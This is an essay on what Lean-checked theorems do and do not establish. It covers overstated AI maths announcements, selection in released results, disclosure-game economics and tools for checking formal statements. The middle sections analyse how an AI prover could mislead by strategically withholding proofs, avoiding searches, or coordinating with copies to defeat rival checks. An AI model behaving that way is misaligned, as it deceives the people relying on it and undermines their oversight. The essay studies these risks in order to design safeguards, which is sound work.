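In the opening paragraph of its announcement, OpenAI says that the equations develop a singularity in finite time, without mentioning a force. It mentions the force only further down, where it describes the result and names statements C and D. In the same post, OpenAI stresses that it solved the unforced version of a related problem about fluids without viscosity, so it evidently knew that the distinction mattered. Some press coverage, such as NDTV Profit's *What's Navier-Stokes?*, reports that OpenAI's system found that a smooth fluid can develop a singularity, but never mentions that the result needs a force.

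An automated prover could produce the same confusion even without any publicity. If it tries all four versions of a question, it will tend to prove the easiest one first, just as a search through several translations favours the trivial one.

### An easier problem with the same number

An expert could look up the official text of the Navier–Stokes problem and find the force, but the text of Erdős problem 124, which Harmonic's prover Aristotle solved in late 2025, was itself faulty.

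In the version that Aristotle solved, you choose some different whole numbers $d_1, \dots, d_r$, all at least 3, and list the powers of each one, starting with 1. For 3, 4 and 7 the lists are 1, 3, 9, 27, …, then 1, 4, 16, 64, …, and 1, 7, 49, 343, …. The question is whether you can make every large enough whole number by adding entries from the lists, using each entry at most once, provided that

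$$\frac{1}{d_1 - 1} + \dots + \frac{1}{d_r - 1} \ge 1$$

For 3, 4 and 7 this sum is exactly 1.

The answer follows from Brown's criterion, applied to the lists merged in increasing order. If the first entry is 1 and each later entry is at most one more than the sum of everything before it, you can make every positive whole number. If the next entry is $N$, then for each base $d$, the powers of $d$ below $N$ have already appeared and add up to at least $(N-1)/(d-1)$. Over all the bases, the condition above makes the total at least $N - 1$, as the criterion requires.

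The harder version starts each list at a higher power, which removes the 1s the argument needs to begin. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who explained that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of Brown's criterion. Erdős stated the problem in three papers and omitted the hypothesis in two of them. Boris Alexeev, a mathematician at Harmonic, gave the problem to Aristotle, which found and formalized a proof within hours.

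Alexeev described his formal statement as a faithful version of "(a strengthening of) the conjecture stated on this page", meaning the problem's page on a public website. He was careful not to claim that it matched what Erdős had intended. On the Lean forum, in a thread that Nguyễn (2025) started, *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London asked for somebody who knew the Erdős problems to confirm the statement "before everyone goes crazy". He also suspected a fault in Google DeepMind's formal version, probably the unintended extra hypothesis that *Formal Conjectures* describes. If so, there were two separate slips, and a better translation would have corrected DeepMind's but reproduced Erdős's.

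Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, has often had to work out which version of an unclear problem was the most sensible, according to Quanta Magazine. The posted problem can therefore be a reconstruction. If the reconstruction is wrong, the proof checker won't detect the error, and neither will a person who compares the Lean code with the website.

### Text that no checker reads

Most readers of a checked theorem see only its accompanying text, such as a title or summary. Some of that text can even be inside the Lean file:

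```lean
/-- Settles a conjecture that has been open since 1952. -/
theorem historic_breakthrough : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
```

Lean accepts this theorem without checking the comment in the first line or the boast in the name.

A better checker wouldn't help, because whether a result is new or important depends on what other people have published and what mathematicians care about, and neither follows from the axioms. A program could search Mathlib for the same theorem or try to derive it in a few steps, which would expose the example above. But the search would miss a great deal of mathematics that is only in papers nobody has formalized.

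OpenAI has had trouble with claims of novelty at least twice. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then one of its vice presidents, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that GPT-5 had found existing solutions in the literature. Bloom's website listed the problems as open only because he didn't know of a solution. Weil deleted his post. The theorems may all have been true, and a Lean proof of each would not have exposed the mistake, which was about whether the solutions were new.

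In the second case, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from the summer of 2026, presents ten results by an early version of GPT-6 Astra, each with a formal proof in Lean. On August 1, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted the company's description of the problems as having "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Experts who read the long paper in detail told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from the recent literature without proper citation. If they are right, the company's description was wrong even though the proofs were sound. SiliconANGLE (2026) had warned that mathematicians would still need to judge whether a result matters, even though Lean removes the need to trust the model.

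A checker also doesn't test whether a proof's ideas are credited to the right people, so the same Lean file could pass whether or not they are. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University who was working on a related problem, insists that the key ideas behind the Navier–Stokes proof belong to Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba. More than 8,000 mathematicians signed a statement criticizing OpenAI for announcing the result too hastily to write it up properly or cite earlier work, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

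### Checked and unchecked results in one release

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the unreleased model behind the Navier–Stokes proof. It grouped them into 372 families of related results. By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalization, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

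OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved math problems* reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two took from it. OpenAI also revised 14 more, with fixes to proofs, statements and an outdated citation. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI with finding the problems, while Infobae's November article credits outside experts.

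Presumably none of the three had an accepted Lean proof of its main result, since OpenAI would have had no reason to withdraw a manuscript that had one. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the collection to turn out correct or fixable, but expects some errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the proofs without Lean verification. Buzzard looked at thirty of the manuscripts in his own field, number theory. Only seven struck him as relevant, and only one had been checked in Lean.

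The risk in a mixed release is that the checked results lend their reputation to the others. They do provide some evidence about them, because a model that gets hundreds of difficult proofs right is probably a good mathematician. But the errors are concentrated in the unchecked part. If a share $c$ of the results have checked proofs of faithful statements, and a share $e$ of all the results are wrong, then every wrong result is among the unchecked ones, and the error rate there is

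$$\frac{e}{1-c}$$

Suppose the overall error rate were 5%, a figure I made up because nobody knows the real one. With $c = 0.42$, the error rate among the unchecked results would then be 8.6%. So a reader who applies the overall rate to a manuscript without a Lean proof will be too confident in it.

Readers have few other ways to judge these manuscripts. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. The colleague would have thrown it "straight into the bin" if he had received it as a journal editor. An expert can often spot a weak argument in a person's badly written paper, but this is much harder when the whole paper is impossible to follow.

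OpenAI disclosed the difference, calling the manuscripts raw research data and warning that some of the results without a formalization could contain errors. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* repeated the warning. But the headline of ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) described 372 families of full and partial results, many of them unchecked, as 372 solved problems. The article itself explains that other experts had not reviewed all of the work.

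### Who misled whom, and does intent matter?

If the critics have the facts right, the two novelty claims were simply false, so they aren't cases of misleading people with the truth.

The Navier–Stokes announcement is a better example. A reader who stops after the first paragraph will probably believe that a fluid left to itself can break down, which nobody has proved. I think that paragraph is misleading for a general audience, even though a specialist can learn from the full post exactly what OpenAI proved. NDTV Profit bears more of the blame for misleading its own readers, who had no later section to correct them. Alexeev misled nobody about problem 124. People who heard only that an AI had solved an Erdős problem got the wrong idea, but the error began with Erdős, who did not intend to deceive anyone.

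As that case suggests, a reader can end up equally wrong whether or not anyone meant to deceive them. Intent matters more for assigning blame and predicting what will happen next time. Honest mistakes should understate a result about as often as they overstate it. All the errors described here overstated the result, as you would expect if people choose their words partly to attract attention. However, the sample is biased, since hardly anyone writes an article about a company that understated a theorem. Evans and colleagues similarly define an AI's lie by looking for optimisation instead of intent.

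The same test could apply to an AI system that writes its own summaries. If its developers reward it for summaries that impress readers, it will learn not to mention the force. They could forbid it to write any prose, but somebody would still have to describe the theorem to the public, and in these cases company executives and headline writers made the boldest claims.

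## What can a system convey by what it leaves unproved?

An AI system can mislead people even if it writes no prose and every theorem it releases faithfully states the question someone asked, because it decides which proofs to release and people draw conclusions from the missing ones. If a system that usually answers questions about scheduling returns nothing when a company asks whether its algorithm is optimal, the company will start to doubt the algorithm.

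A system that can only prove a claim or stay silent is in much the same position as the sender in what economists call a disclosure game. The sender has some information and can prove it to a receiver or withhold it, but cannot lie about it. The receiver sees what the sender reveals and then acts.

### Why silence can be bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller with a closed box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number, and the buyers know that he knows. He may label the box "at least 6 apples" or leave it blank, but any label must be true.

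If a box of apples is labeled "at least 6", it must hold exactly 6, because a seller with 7 would have written "at least 7" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a box with no label must be empty, since even a seller with one apple would have gained by mentioning it. Buyers therefore assume the worst that any label allows, and the seller's best response is to disclose the true number. Economists call this "unraveling" because the sellers with the most to show disclose first, which makes silence look worse for everyone else, until nobody gains by staying silent.

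Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a more general version for a salesman who wants to sell as much as possible. Let $x$ be everything the salesman knows, $q(x)$ the quality a buyer would expect after seeing all of it, and $b(x)$ the quality the buyer expects after the report the salesman actually makes. Then

$$b(x) \ge q(x)\ \text{ for every } x, \qquad E[b(x)] = E[q(x)]$$

The inequality holds because the salesman could always reveal everything, so he would never choose a report that left the buyer with a lower estimate than full disclosure would. The equation holds because a buyer who understands how the salesman behaves is right on average. Since $b$ is never below $q$ and has the same average, the two must be equal, which means the salesman conceals nothing that matters to the buyer.

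Milgrom points out that this takes an extreme view of what buyers can verify, because they have to be able to check the statement "I have reported everything I know" as well as the facts about the product. He suggests making the amount of information random and impossible to verify, but does not pursue the idea.

### When the sender may have nothing to show

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change their company's share price. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) summarises one of his answers. A manager may have no evidence, and a manager who has some can disclose it or pretend to have none. Unraveling then fails because a manager without evidence cannot prove that they have none.

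Grossman's apples can show how far it fails. Say the seller has counted the apples with probability $p$ and otherwise has no idea how many there are, and every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. A seller who has counted fewer than some number $t$ leaves the box blank. Treating the number of apples as continuous, buyers who see a blank box expect it to hold

$$\frac{(1-p)\cdot 50 + p\cdot\frac{t}{100}\cdot\frac{t}{2}}{(1-p) + p\cdot\frac{t}{100}}$$

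apples. A seller with exactly $t$ apples must be indifferent between a label and a blank box, so this number equals $t$, which gives

$$t = 100\cdot\frac{\sqrt{1-p}}{1+\sqrt{1-p}}$$

If 75% of sellers have counted their apples, those who find fewer than about 33 stay silent. Even at 96%, those who find fewer than about 17 do. $t$ falls to 0 only when $p$ reaches 1, which is Grossman's result. The buyers are right on average but wrong about particular boxes. At 75%, a seller who hides that a box holds only 10 apples is paid for about 33, and so is an honest seller who never counted, whose boxes hold 50 on average.

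Unraveling can also fail when disclosure is expensive, as *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) notes in its review of this literature. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies another obstacle, a receiver with only a few possible actions. Suppose the price is fixed and a buyer will take a box only if they expect it to hold at least 60 apples. If every seller with 20 or more apples writes "at least 20", those boxes average 60, so the buyer takes them all, and a seller with 85 apples gains nothing by being more precise.

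### What a missing proof can mean

These economists were writing about sellers and managers, and did not make the comparison with AI provers. *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* does discuss an AI in this position. The essay describes a hostile but very capable machine, which it calls a genie, that communicates through a filter. The filter reports that the genie has found a proof only if the genie supplies a valid one, so the essay concludes that the genie can be dishonest only by failing to produce a proof that it could have found.

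A prover is more like Dye's manager than Grossman's seller, because a proof can be missing for several reasons even if the system withholds nothing. The most obvious reason is that the claim is false and so has no valid proof.

The claim may also be true but impossible to prove from the axioms. *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (2024) shows that such claims exist for the set theory ZFC, if ZFC is consistent. The argument uses a set $G$ of whole numbers whose members a computer can list, although no program can decide for every number whether it belongs to $G$. If ZFC could prove every true statement of the form "$m$ is not in $G$", a program could decide whether any $m$ belongs to $G$ by listing the members of $G$ while searching through all possible proofs, because one of the two searches would eventually succeed. No such program exists, so some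 true statement of this form has no proof in ZFC.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) describes a similar case in computing: a program that receives a secret, searches for a certificate of its own safety, and publishes the secret if it finds one. A reliable certifier can't certify this program, because the certificate would cause the leak. So the search never succeeds, and the program is safe. This conclusion depends on assuming that the certifier is reliable, which a proof-based certifier generally can't establish about itself. The paper also constructs a program that leaks but that no reliable certifier can certify as leaking.

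When a system leaves a statement unproved, the most common reason in practice is probably that a proof exists and the system didn't find it. Proofs can be extremely long, and a search has to stop somewhere. A system could show that there is no proof shorter than some length by checking every shorter candidate, but the number of candidates roughly doubles with every extra bit, so this is feasible only for tiny proofs.

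Readers may also be unsure of an AI's motives. Everyone knows that the apple seller wants buyers to expect more apples. But a reader who doesn't know whether a system would prefer people to believe a claim or disbelieve it can't tell which proofs it would want to hide.

### How silence misleads

Take a claim that is as likely to be true as false. If it is true, the system finds a proof with probability 0.9, and if it is false, the system never finds one. Let $r$ be the share of the proofs it finds that it releases. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the claim is true when the system is silent is

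$$P(\text{true}\mid\text{silence}) = \frac{\tfrac12(1-0.9r)}{\tfrac12(1-0.9r)+\tfrac12} = \frac{1-0.9r}{2-0.9r}$$

A reader who assumes that the system releases every proof it finds sets $r = 1$ and calculates a probability of $0.1/1.1$, or about 9%, that the claim is true. If the system in fact withholds every proof, $r$ is 0 and the system is silent whether the claim is true or false. Its silence then carries no information, and the correct probability is still 50%.

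The reader's estimate has dropped from 50% to 9% for no good reason, although the system has made no statement, false or otherwise. The error is even larger when the system is withholding a proof, because the claim is then certainly true and the reader still gives it a 9% chance.

A system that withheld every proof would soon look useless, because a reader should expect about 450 proofs from a thousand claims like this. A system that withholds proofs on only one subject is much harder to notice. Its record would justify a value of $r$ close to 1, and the reader would naturally apply that value to the one subject where that value is too high. A missing proof on that subject is therefore more misleading when the system is more reliable on other subjects.

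A more suspicious reader might think the system is as likely to withhold everything as to release everything. If the system stayed silent, this reader would give the claim a 35% chance of being true. Such a reader is harder to fool, but also learns less from the silence of an honest system that looked hard and found nothing.

### Releasing one side's theorems

A system can also mislead by releasing some theorems and withholding others. Each released theorem can fully answer its own question, unlike a proof of an easier variant of a famous problem, but readers may still draw false conclusions from the collection.

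Suppose a company wants to know which of two scheduling algorithms, A or B, is better across many kinds of workload. It thinks A is equally likely to win on 80% of them or on 20%. The system releases five checked theorems, each showing that A wins on a different kind of workload. If the system had picked those five kinds at random, the theorems would be $(0.8/0.2)^5 = 1{,}024$ times as likely under the 80% possibility as under the 20% one, and the company could be 99.9% sure that A is the better choice.

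But perhaps the system settled the matter for 20 randomly chosen kinds of workload, and it releases five theorems in A's favour whenever it has that many. Even if A wins on only 20% of workloads, there is a 37% chance of finding five such theorems among 20, so the company should be only 73% sure. If the system examined 100 kinds, it would almost certainly find five either way, so the same five theorems should leave the company back at 50%.

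Milgrom analyses a salesman who has $N$ pieces of data and a buyer who can take in only $k$ of them. In the equilibrium he describes, the salesman reports the $k$ most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes that the others are no better than the worst one reported. The buyer isn't fooled, but this buyer knows $N$, whereas the reader of a list of theorems usually doesn't know how many results the list was chosen from.

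When OpenAI released ten mathematical results in the summer of 2026, it called them "a selection of ten results" but didn't say in its announcement how many problems the model had tried, an omission Willison noticed at the time. The theorems are equally true however many it tried, but a model that solved ten out of twelve problems would be far more impressive than one that solved ten out of a thousand. The difficulty of the problems matters too. Terence Tao warned, according to The Decoder, that the Erdős problems differ in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude" and that hardly anyone has seriously studied many of the easier ones.

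### Fixing the questions first

The simplest remedy for selection is to have someone else choose the questions before the system starts work. The reader can then count the failures as well as the successes.

In early 2026, a group of mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions they had not published. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company ran an internal model on all ten and shared its attempts. Scientific American described the overall results from AI systems as lukewarm, a judgement that required knowing the failures as well as the successes. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) justifies the research organisation's own list of open problems in the same way, saying it can provide a "denominator" for AI's contributions to mathematics.

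A fixed list still allows other kinds of selection. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* reports that OpenAI's first attempts at First Proof involved human prompting that broke the rules, and the organisers planned tighter controls for a second round. The problems chosen can also favour some fields. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* acknowledges that its pilot set leans towards combinatorics and number theory, where Epoch AI found the most problems with computer-checkable solutions.

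Someone who has their own question can fix it in advance, which stops the system from answering a more convenient one. But they have to know what to ask. The company that needs ten machines may never think to ask about a workload on which its algorithm fails badly. And if the system returns nothing, the person still can't tell why.

### Trying to prove both sides

Silence tells the reader more if the system has to look for a proof of the claim $S$ and a proof of its negation, as AlphaProof does. Let $d_1$ be the chance of finding a proof of $S$ when it is true, and $d_0$ the chance of finding a disproof when it is false. If the two were equally likely at the start and the system releases everything it finds, then

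$$P(S\mid\text{silence}) = \frac{1-d_1}{(1-d_1)+(1-d_0)}$$

If both chances are 0.9, silence leaves the probability of $S$ at 50%, so it is no longer evidence against $S$. An honest system is also silent less often, on about 10% of such questions instead of the 55% when it looks only for proofs of $S$, so a system that withholds many proofs will stand out.

An honest system would be silent on about ten of 100 questions, give or take three, so nobody would notice if a system also withheld two answers on the questions that matter most. The chance of proving a true claim, $d_1$, also often differs from the chance of refuting a false one, $d_0$. A single counterexample can refute a claim about all numbers, while a proof may take hundreds of pages. If $d_1$ is 0.5 and $d_0$ is 0.9, silence raises the claim's probability from 50% to 83%, and a reader who doesn't know these rates can't interpret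 the silence.

Some claims can be neither proved nor disproved from a given set of axioms. The best-known example is the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, which Lean's standard axioms don't settle. A system may then be able to prove that the axioms don't decide the question, which would at least explain why it gave neither a proof nor a disproof. The larger difficulty is enforcing the obligation to search for a disproof, because a cursory search looks much like a thorough one that failed.

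### Keeping a log of attempts

Readers could use a log to check whether the system tried to prove a statement. The proof checker already receives every complete proof the system submits, so its operator could record each one the kernel accepts and publish the list. The system could then no longer hide a proof the kernel had accepted.

Economic theory suggests that even an incomplete log would help. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* studies investors who sometimes find out whether a company has received information. The more likely they are to find out, the worse the news must be for the company to withhold it. By analogy, a system with something to hide would release more if auditors might discover that it had found a proof.

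This works only if neither the system nor anyone who shares its interests can edit the log. A developer who would rather not publish an awkward theorem is therefore a poor choice to keep the log. The log also records only what reaches the checker, and a capable model might see how a proof would go without ever writing down the last step.

A system might also avoid looking for a proof. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) studies senders who start out knowing no more than the receiver and privately decide what to learn before they communicate. Similarly, a prover that predicts an unwelcome answer could spend its time on other questions, leaving it with no proof to disclose. A log of computing time would show that the prover had neglected the question, but not whether it had a good reason.

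### Asking a rival

A second prover can find proofs that the first one withholds. In the earlier example, where the claim started at 50%, assume that the first system withholds every proof and that a second, honest system finds proofs of true claims with probability 0.9. If neither gives a proof, the probability should fall to 9%, because only the second system's failure to give one is evidence. A reader who believed that both systems were honest and that their failures were independent would go down to about 1%, which is too low.

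A rival prover, like a second proof checker, helps less if it tends to fail where the first one does, and models trained on similar data tend to find the same claims hard. The rival also needs a reason to look for the missing proofs. The maker of algorithm B would pay for theorems that favour B, but many questions have no wealthy party on the other side, and sometimes only one company has a prover good enough to answer them.

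Rival provers may also cooperate. *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* proposed putting the same kind of question to a series of separate genies, freeing each one that produced a proof and destroying the rest. One reader objected that the genies could predict one another's behaviour and coordinate without contact. The author first defended the idea, then added a note that the scheme "doesn't work at all". The worry is most serious for copies of one model, since they would presumably withhold the same proofs for the same reasons. A prover from a competing developer is a better choice, provided it doesn't have the same reason to withhold proofs.

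## How can a reader find out what a checked theorem claims?

A reader can find out what a theorem claims without reading its proof. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), far more than anyone could read. Because they didn't need to read it all, the Lean and Mathlib communities were able to certify a day after he released it that it proved the Riemann Hypothesis itself and not a similar statement.

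Someone first writes down a target statement, before the proof exists, and a program later confirms that the proof establishes exactly that statement. People then work out what the statement claims by reading its definitions, testing it on facts they already know, checking that something satisfies its hypotheses, and translating it back into ordinary words.

### Writing the target first

A target file for the Riemann Hypothesis can be this short:

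```lean
import Mathlib

theorem target : RiemannHypothesis := by
  sorry
```

Here `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The prover has to replace it without changing the line above.

Someone other than the prover should write the target statement, because the prover may favour a version that is easy to prove. Even an honest person reads a statement more generously after spending months on its proof. An outsider who writes the target early can still make a mistake, but the mistake will help the prover only by chance.

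`RiemannHypothesis` is a definition in Mathlib. It belongs to a project that Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe, and a journal published their paper sixteen months before Alpöge's announcement. The definition is

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0) (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
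```

The zeta function $\zeta$ takes a complex number $s$, which has a real part and an imaginary part. If the real part is greater than 1, then

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

and there is only one way to extend this smoothly to every other complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at $-2, -4, -6$ and so on. Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part $1/2$, and the Lean definition is the same claim with the exceptions written out as hypotheses.

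The standards for accepting a proof also existed beforehand. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints the two communities' joint statement, which refers to four criteria from a post dated November 12 on mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, the Xena Project. Under these criteria, the theorem statement must be correct, the library must compile, the code must prove that theorem statement, and the proof must be valid. Alpöge released his files eight days after the post's date.

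A target also needs a version number. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a checklist for people who believe they have proved something, says that Mathlib typically changes many times a day. If someone changed a definition after the target was written but before the proof arrived, the same text could mean something else.

### Comparing the proof with the target

A reader who compares the main theorem in the prover's file with the target by eye can miss a misleading name, notation or definition. A library can also compile without errors because the build did not include the file containing the main theorem, which is why the checklist has a separate entry for this.

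Comparator, the developers' tool for untrusted proofs, avoids these problems. It takes the target file, the prover's file, the names of the theorems to compare and a list of permitted axioms. It builds the prover's file in a sandbox, which restricts what programs hidden in the file can do, and exports the result. It then compares each theorem's statement in the two files as trees of symbols, along with every definition the statements depend on, and checks that the proof is valid and uses only the permitted axioms. An older tool, SafeVerify, makes a similar comparison between compiled files. Neither tool compares displayed text, so notation and reassuring names don't affect the result. An extra hypothesis, a swapped quantifier or an altered definition leads to a rejection.

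For Alpöge's proof, volunteers wrote a file that isolates the statement and imports only Mathlib. Checks with Comparator and with a separate comparison function in con-leche both showed that his theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who published a log of his own checks, also found that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

*RH demo* (Duran, 2025) describes a Lean file whose theorem is that a set of assumptions implies `RiemannHypothesis`. Duran is open about this and asks others to verify the assumptions independently, but someone who saw only that Lean had accepted a theorem about the Riemann Hypothesis could easily miss it. A list of axioms wouldn't reveal the assumptions, because they are hypotheses of the theorem. The comparison would reject a file like this because the theorem's statement and `RiemannHypothesis` are different trees.

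A reader may sometimes allow a further axiom. On November 29, Axiom Math announced that it had extended Alpöge's method to a wider family of zeta functions. Its Lean code assumes three outside results as axioms. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, an independent check the next day confirmed that the code compiled and used exactly those three axioms, but somebody still had to verify that they matched the published theorems they stood for. Each extra axiom is another formal statement that may not be faithful, and a false one would make the result worthless.

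Nothing in this step tests the target. If the target itself is a misformalization, a valid proof of it will pass the comparison.

### Reading the definitions

The Riemann target imports only Mathlib, so there were no new definitions to read, but the existing ones can still be hard to read. The series given above makes sense only for some values of $s$, so Mathlib instead builds `riemannZeta` from an integral involving another function, through several layers of definitions.

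Small conventions can change what a formal statement claims. The true zeta function has no value at $s = 1$, where it becomes infinite, but in Lean it must have one, and Mathlib's definitions happen to give about $-0.98$. The first hypothesis in the target therefore already excludes 1, which makes the hypothesis `s ≠ 1` redundant. If the value had been 0, a common default in Mathlib, `s ≠ 1` would have been essential, because without it 1 would be a counterexample to the formal Riemann Hypothesis.

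A list of open problems from the American Institute of Mathematics depends on the same convention. Problem 15 is the conjecture that the zeta function never has a slope of zero at a point where the function itself is zero:

```lean
theorem riemann_zero_simple {z : ℂ} (hz : riemannZeta z = 0) :
    deriv riemannZeta z ≠ 0
```

Mathlib's zeta function has no derivative at 1, so `deriv` returns 0 there. If the function's value at 1 were also 0, the formal statement would be false for a reason unrelated to number theory. The value is $-0.98$, so this problem doesn't arise. Someone reading only these two lines would have no reason to ask about the point 1.

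Readers will therefore catch a wrong definition only if they know both the mathematics and the library's conventions and can stay attentive, so long chains of definitions need to be checked another way.

### Testing the statement on what is already known

The alternative to tracing how Mathlib builds the zeta function is to look at what Mathlib proves about it. Two theorems are enough:

```lean
theorem zeta_eq_tsum_one_div_nat_cpow {s : ℂ} (hs : 1 < s.re) :
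    riemannZeta s = ∑' n : ℕ, 1 / (n : ℂ) ^ s

theorem differentiableAt_riemannZeta {s : ℂ} (hs : s ≠ 1) :
    DifferentiableAt ℂ riemannZeta s
```

The first theorem gives the familiar series when the real part of $s$ is greater than 1. (The sum starts at $n = 0$, but that term is $1/0$, which Lean counts as 0.) The second theorem is that the function has a derivative everywhere except at 1. Complex functions with a derivative are analytic, so the values given by the series determine the function everywhere else except at 1. A reader who understands these two theorems knows what `riemannZeta` is without following its definition.

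Using definitions to prove other theorems also tests them. Loeffler and Stoll's project also includes a proof of Dirichlet's theorem, a nineteenth-century result about primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, that uses L-functions, which are close relatives of the zeta function. A serious error in the definitions would probably have blocked that proof, but a test like this can't detect mistakes in anything the proof doesn't use.

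People can also test the complete statement by deriving consequences from it. If a formal version of a conjecture is too weak, some well-known consequence of the conjecture won't follow from it. If it is too strong, someone may derive a falsehood from it. Root.cz reports that people used computers to confirm some of the proof's concrete consequences for the distribution of primes.

Equivalent forms give a sharper test. Over the years mathematicians have found many statements that are true exactly when the Riemann Hypothesis is, and some look nothing like it. In 2002 Jeffrey Lagarias published one that needs no complex numbers. Write $\sigma(n)$ for the sum of all the divisors of $n$, and $H_n$ for $1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1n$. The Riemann Hypothesis is equivalent to

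$$\sigma(n) \le H_n + e^{H_n}\ln H_n \quad \text{for every } n \ge 1$$

For $n = 12$ the left side is 28 and the right side is about 28.3. Anyone who doubts Mathlib's definition of the zeta function could use Lean to derive a statement like this from the checked theorem. They would then have a checked theorem about divisors, and could use Lagarias's published argument to get from it to the Riemann Hypothesis. HeadTopics reports that Sutherland tested whether Alpöge's proof also yields statements equivalent to the hypothesis.

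But any two proved statements are provably equivalent, as `evt_A` and `evt_C` are, so a formal proof of equivalence is evidence about meaning only if it doesn't rely on the new theorem. It is safest to write the equivalence proof while the conjecture is still open.

Problem 16 on the Institute's list shows how a test can reveal a difference that is hard to see. According to the formal statement, any finite collection of different zeros with positive imaginary parts is linearly independent over the rational numbers, meaning that you can't multiply the zeros by fractions, not all zero, and get a total of zero. Number theorists usually make this conjecture about the imaginary parts alone. To see whether the two versions agree, suppose that one zero were exactly twice as high as another, with $z_1 = \frac12 + i\gamma$ and $z_2 = \frac12 + 2i\gamma$. The usual conjecture would be false, because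 twice the first imaginary part minus the second is 0. But

$$2z_1 - z_2 = \tfrac12$$

and no other choice of fractions gives 0 either, so these two zeros are no counterexample to the formal statement. It is therefore weaker than the usual conjecture. The comment beside the code also describes the zeros rather than their imaginary parts, so this may be what its author intended. But a proof of it wouldn't necessarily settle the question that most people in the field have in mind.

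### Can anything satisfy the hypotheses?

The direct test for a vacuous theorem is to look for something that satisfies its hypotheses. Nothing satisfied those of the theorem that every triangle is equilateral, but once its inequalities are the right way round, an example is easy to find:

```lean
example : ∃ a b c : ℝ, 0 < a ∧ 0 < b ∧ 0 < c ∧
    c < a + b ∧ a < b + c ∧ b < c + a :=
  ⟨3, 4, 5, by norm_num⟩
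```

This example also refutes the corrected theorem, because a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 isn't equilateral.

The Riemann Hypothesis would be vacuous if the zeta function had only trivial zeros. The function has a nontrivial zero at about $\frac12 + 14.13i$, and mathematicians have computed a vast number of others.

Sometimes the test is as hard as the original problem. The assumptions in Duran's theorem are claims about mathematics in general, not about whether a particular object has some property, so somebody would have to prove them to show that they can hold.

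An example that meets the hypotheses may also be too trivial to be informative. A theorem about all groups with certain properties might apply only to the group with one element, and that group would pass the test. Readers should therefore try the case they care about. The company with ten machines should check that its own machines and jobs meet the hypotheses, not just that some factory's do.

This test also doesn't catch a trivial conclusion. Plenty of functions satisfy the hypotheses of `evt_C`, the fake version of the extreme value theorem, but its one-line proof doesn't use those hypotheses. Mathlib's linter, a program that looks for suspicious code, can point out hypotheses that a proof doesn't use. The warning is useful, although a real theorem can also have an unnecessary hypothesis, and a clumsy proof can use a hypothesis it doesn't need.

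### Translating back into words

The last step is to put the formal statement into ordinary language and compare it with the original claim. Code can compile even if nobody has done this. In a thread on the Lean forum in September 2025, someone asked others to confirm that his code compiled and to comment on its structure. Ruben Van de Velde replied, "What do you claim to have proved, in simple prose?" The submitter answered that he wanted to be sure he hadn't missed anything obvious in the build.

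The translator should not see the original first. Someone who knows that a statement should be about balancing weights in exactly one way may read "exactly one" into a formal version that means only "at least one", and so miss the uniqueness condition that Aristotle left out. A translator who starts from the Lean code will write "at least one", and anyone who compares the two sentences will see the difference.

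Having a language model do this takes little effort, even several times over. But Gui and colleagues found that when someone had altered a familiar statement, models tended to restore the original version. The same tendency could lead a model to describe `evt_C` as the extreme value theorem. It probably helps to replace suggestive names with meaningless ones and include the definitions in full, so that the model has to work from the content. Models still make mistakes in both directions when they judge faithfulness. They are most useful for finding discrepancies for a person to confirm, because a reported discrepancy is easy to check, unlike a report that there are none.

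### The Riemann proof in practice

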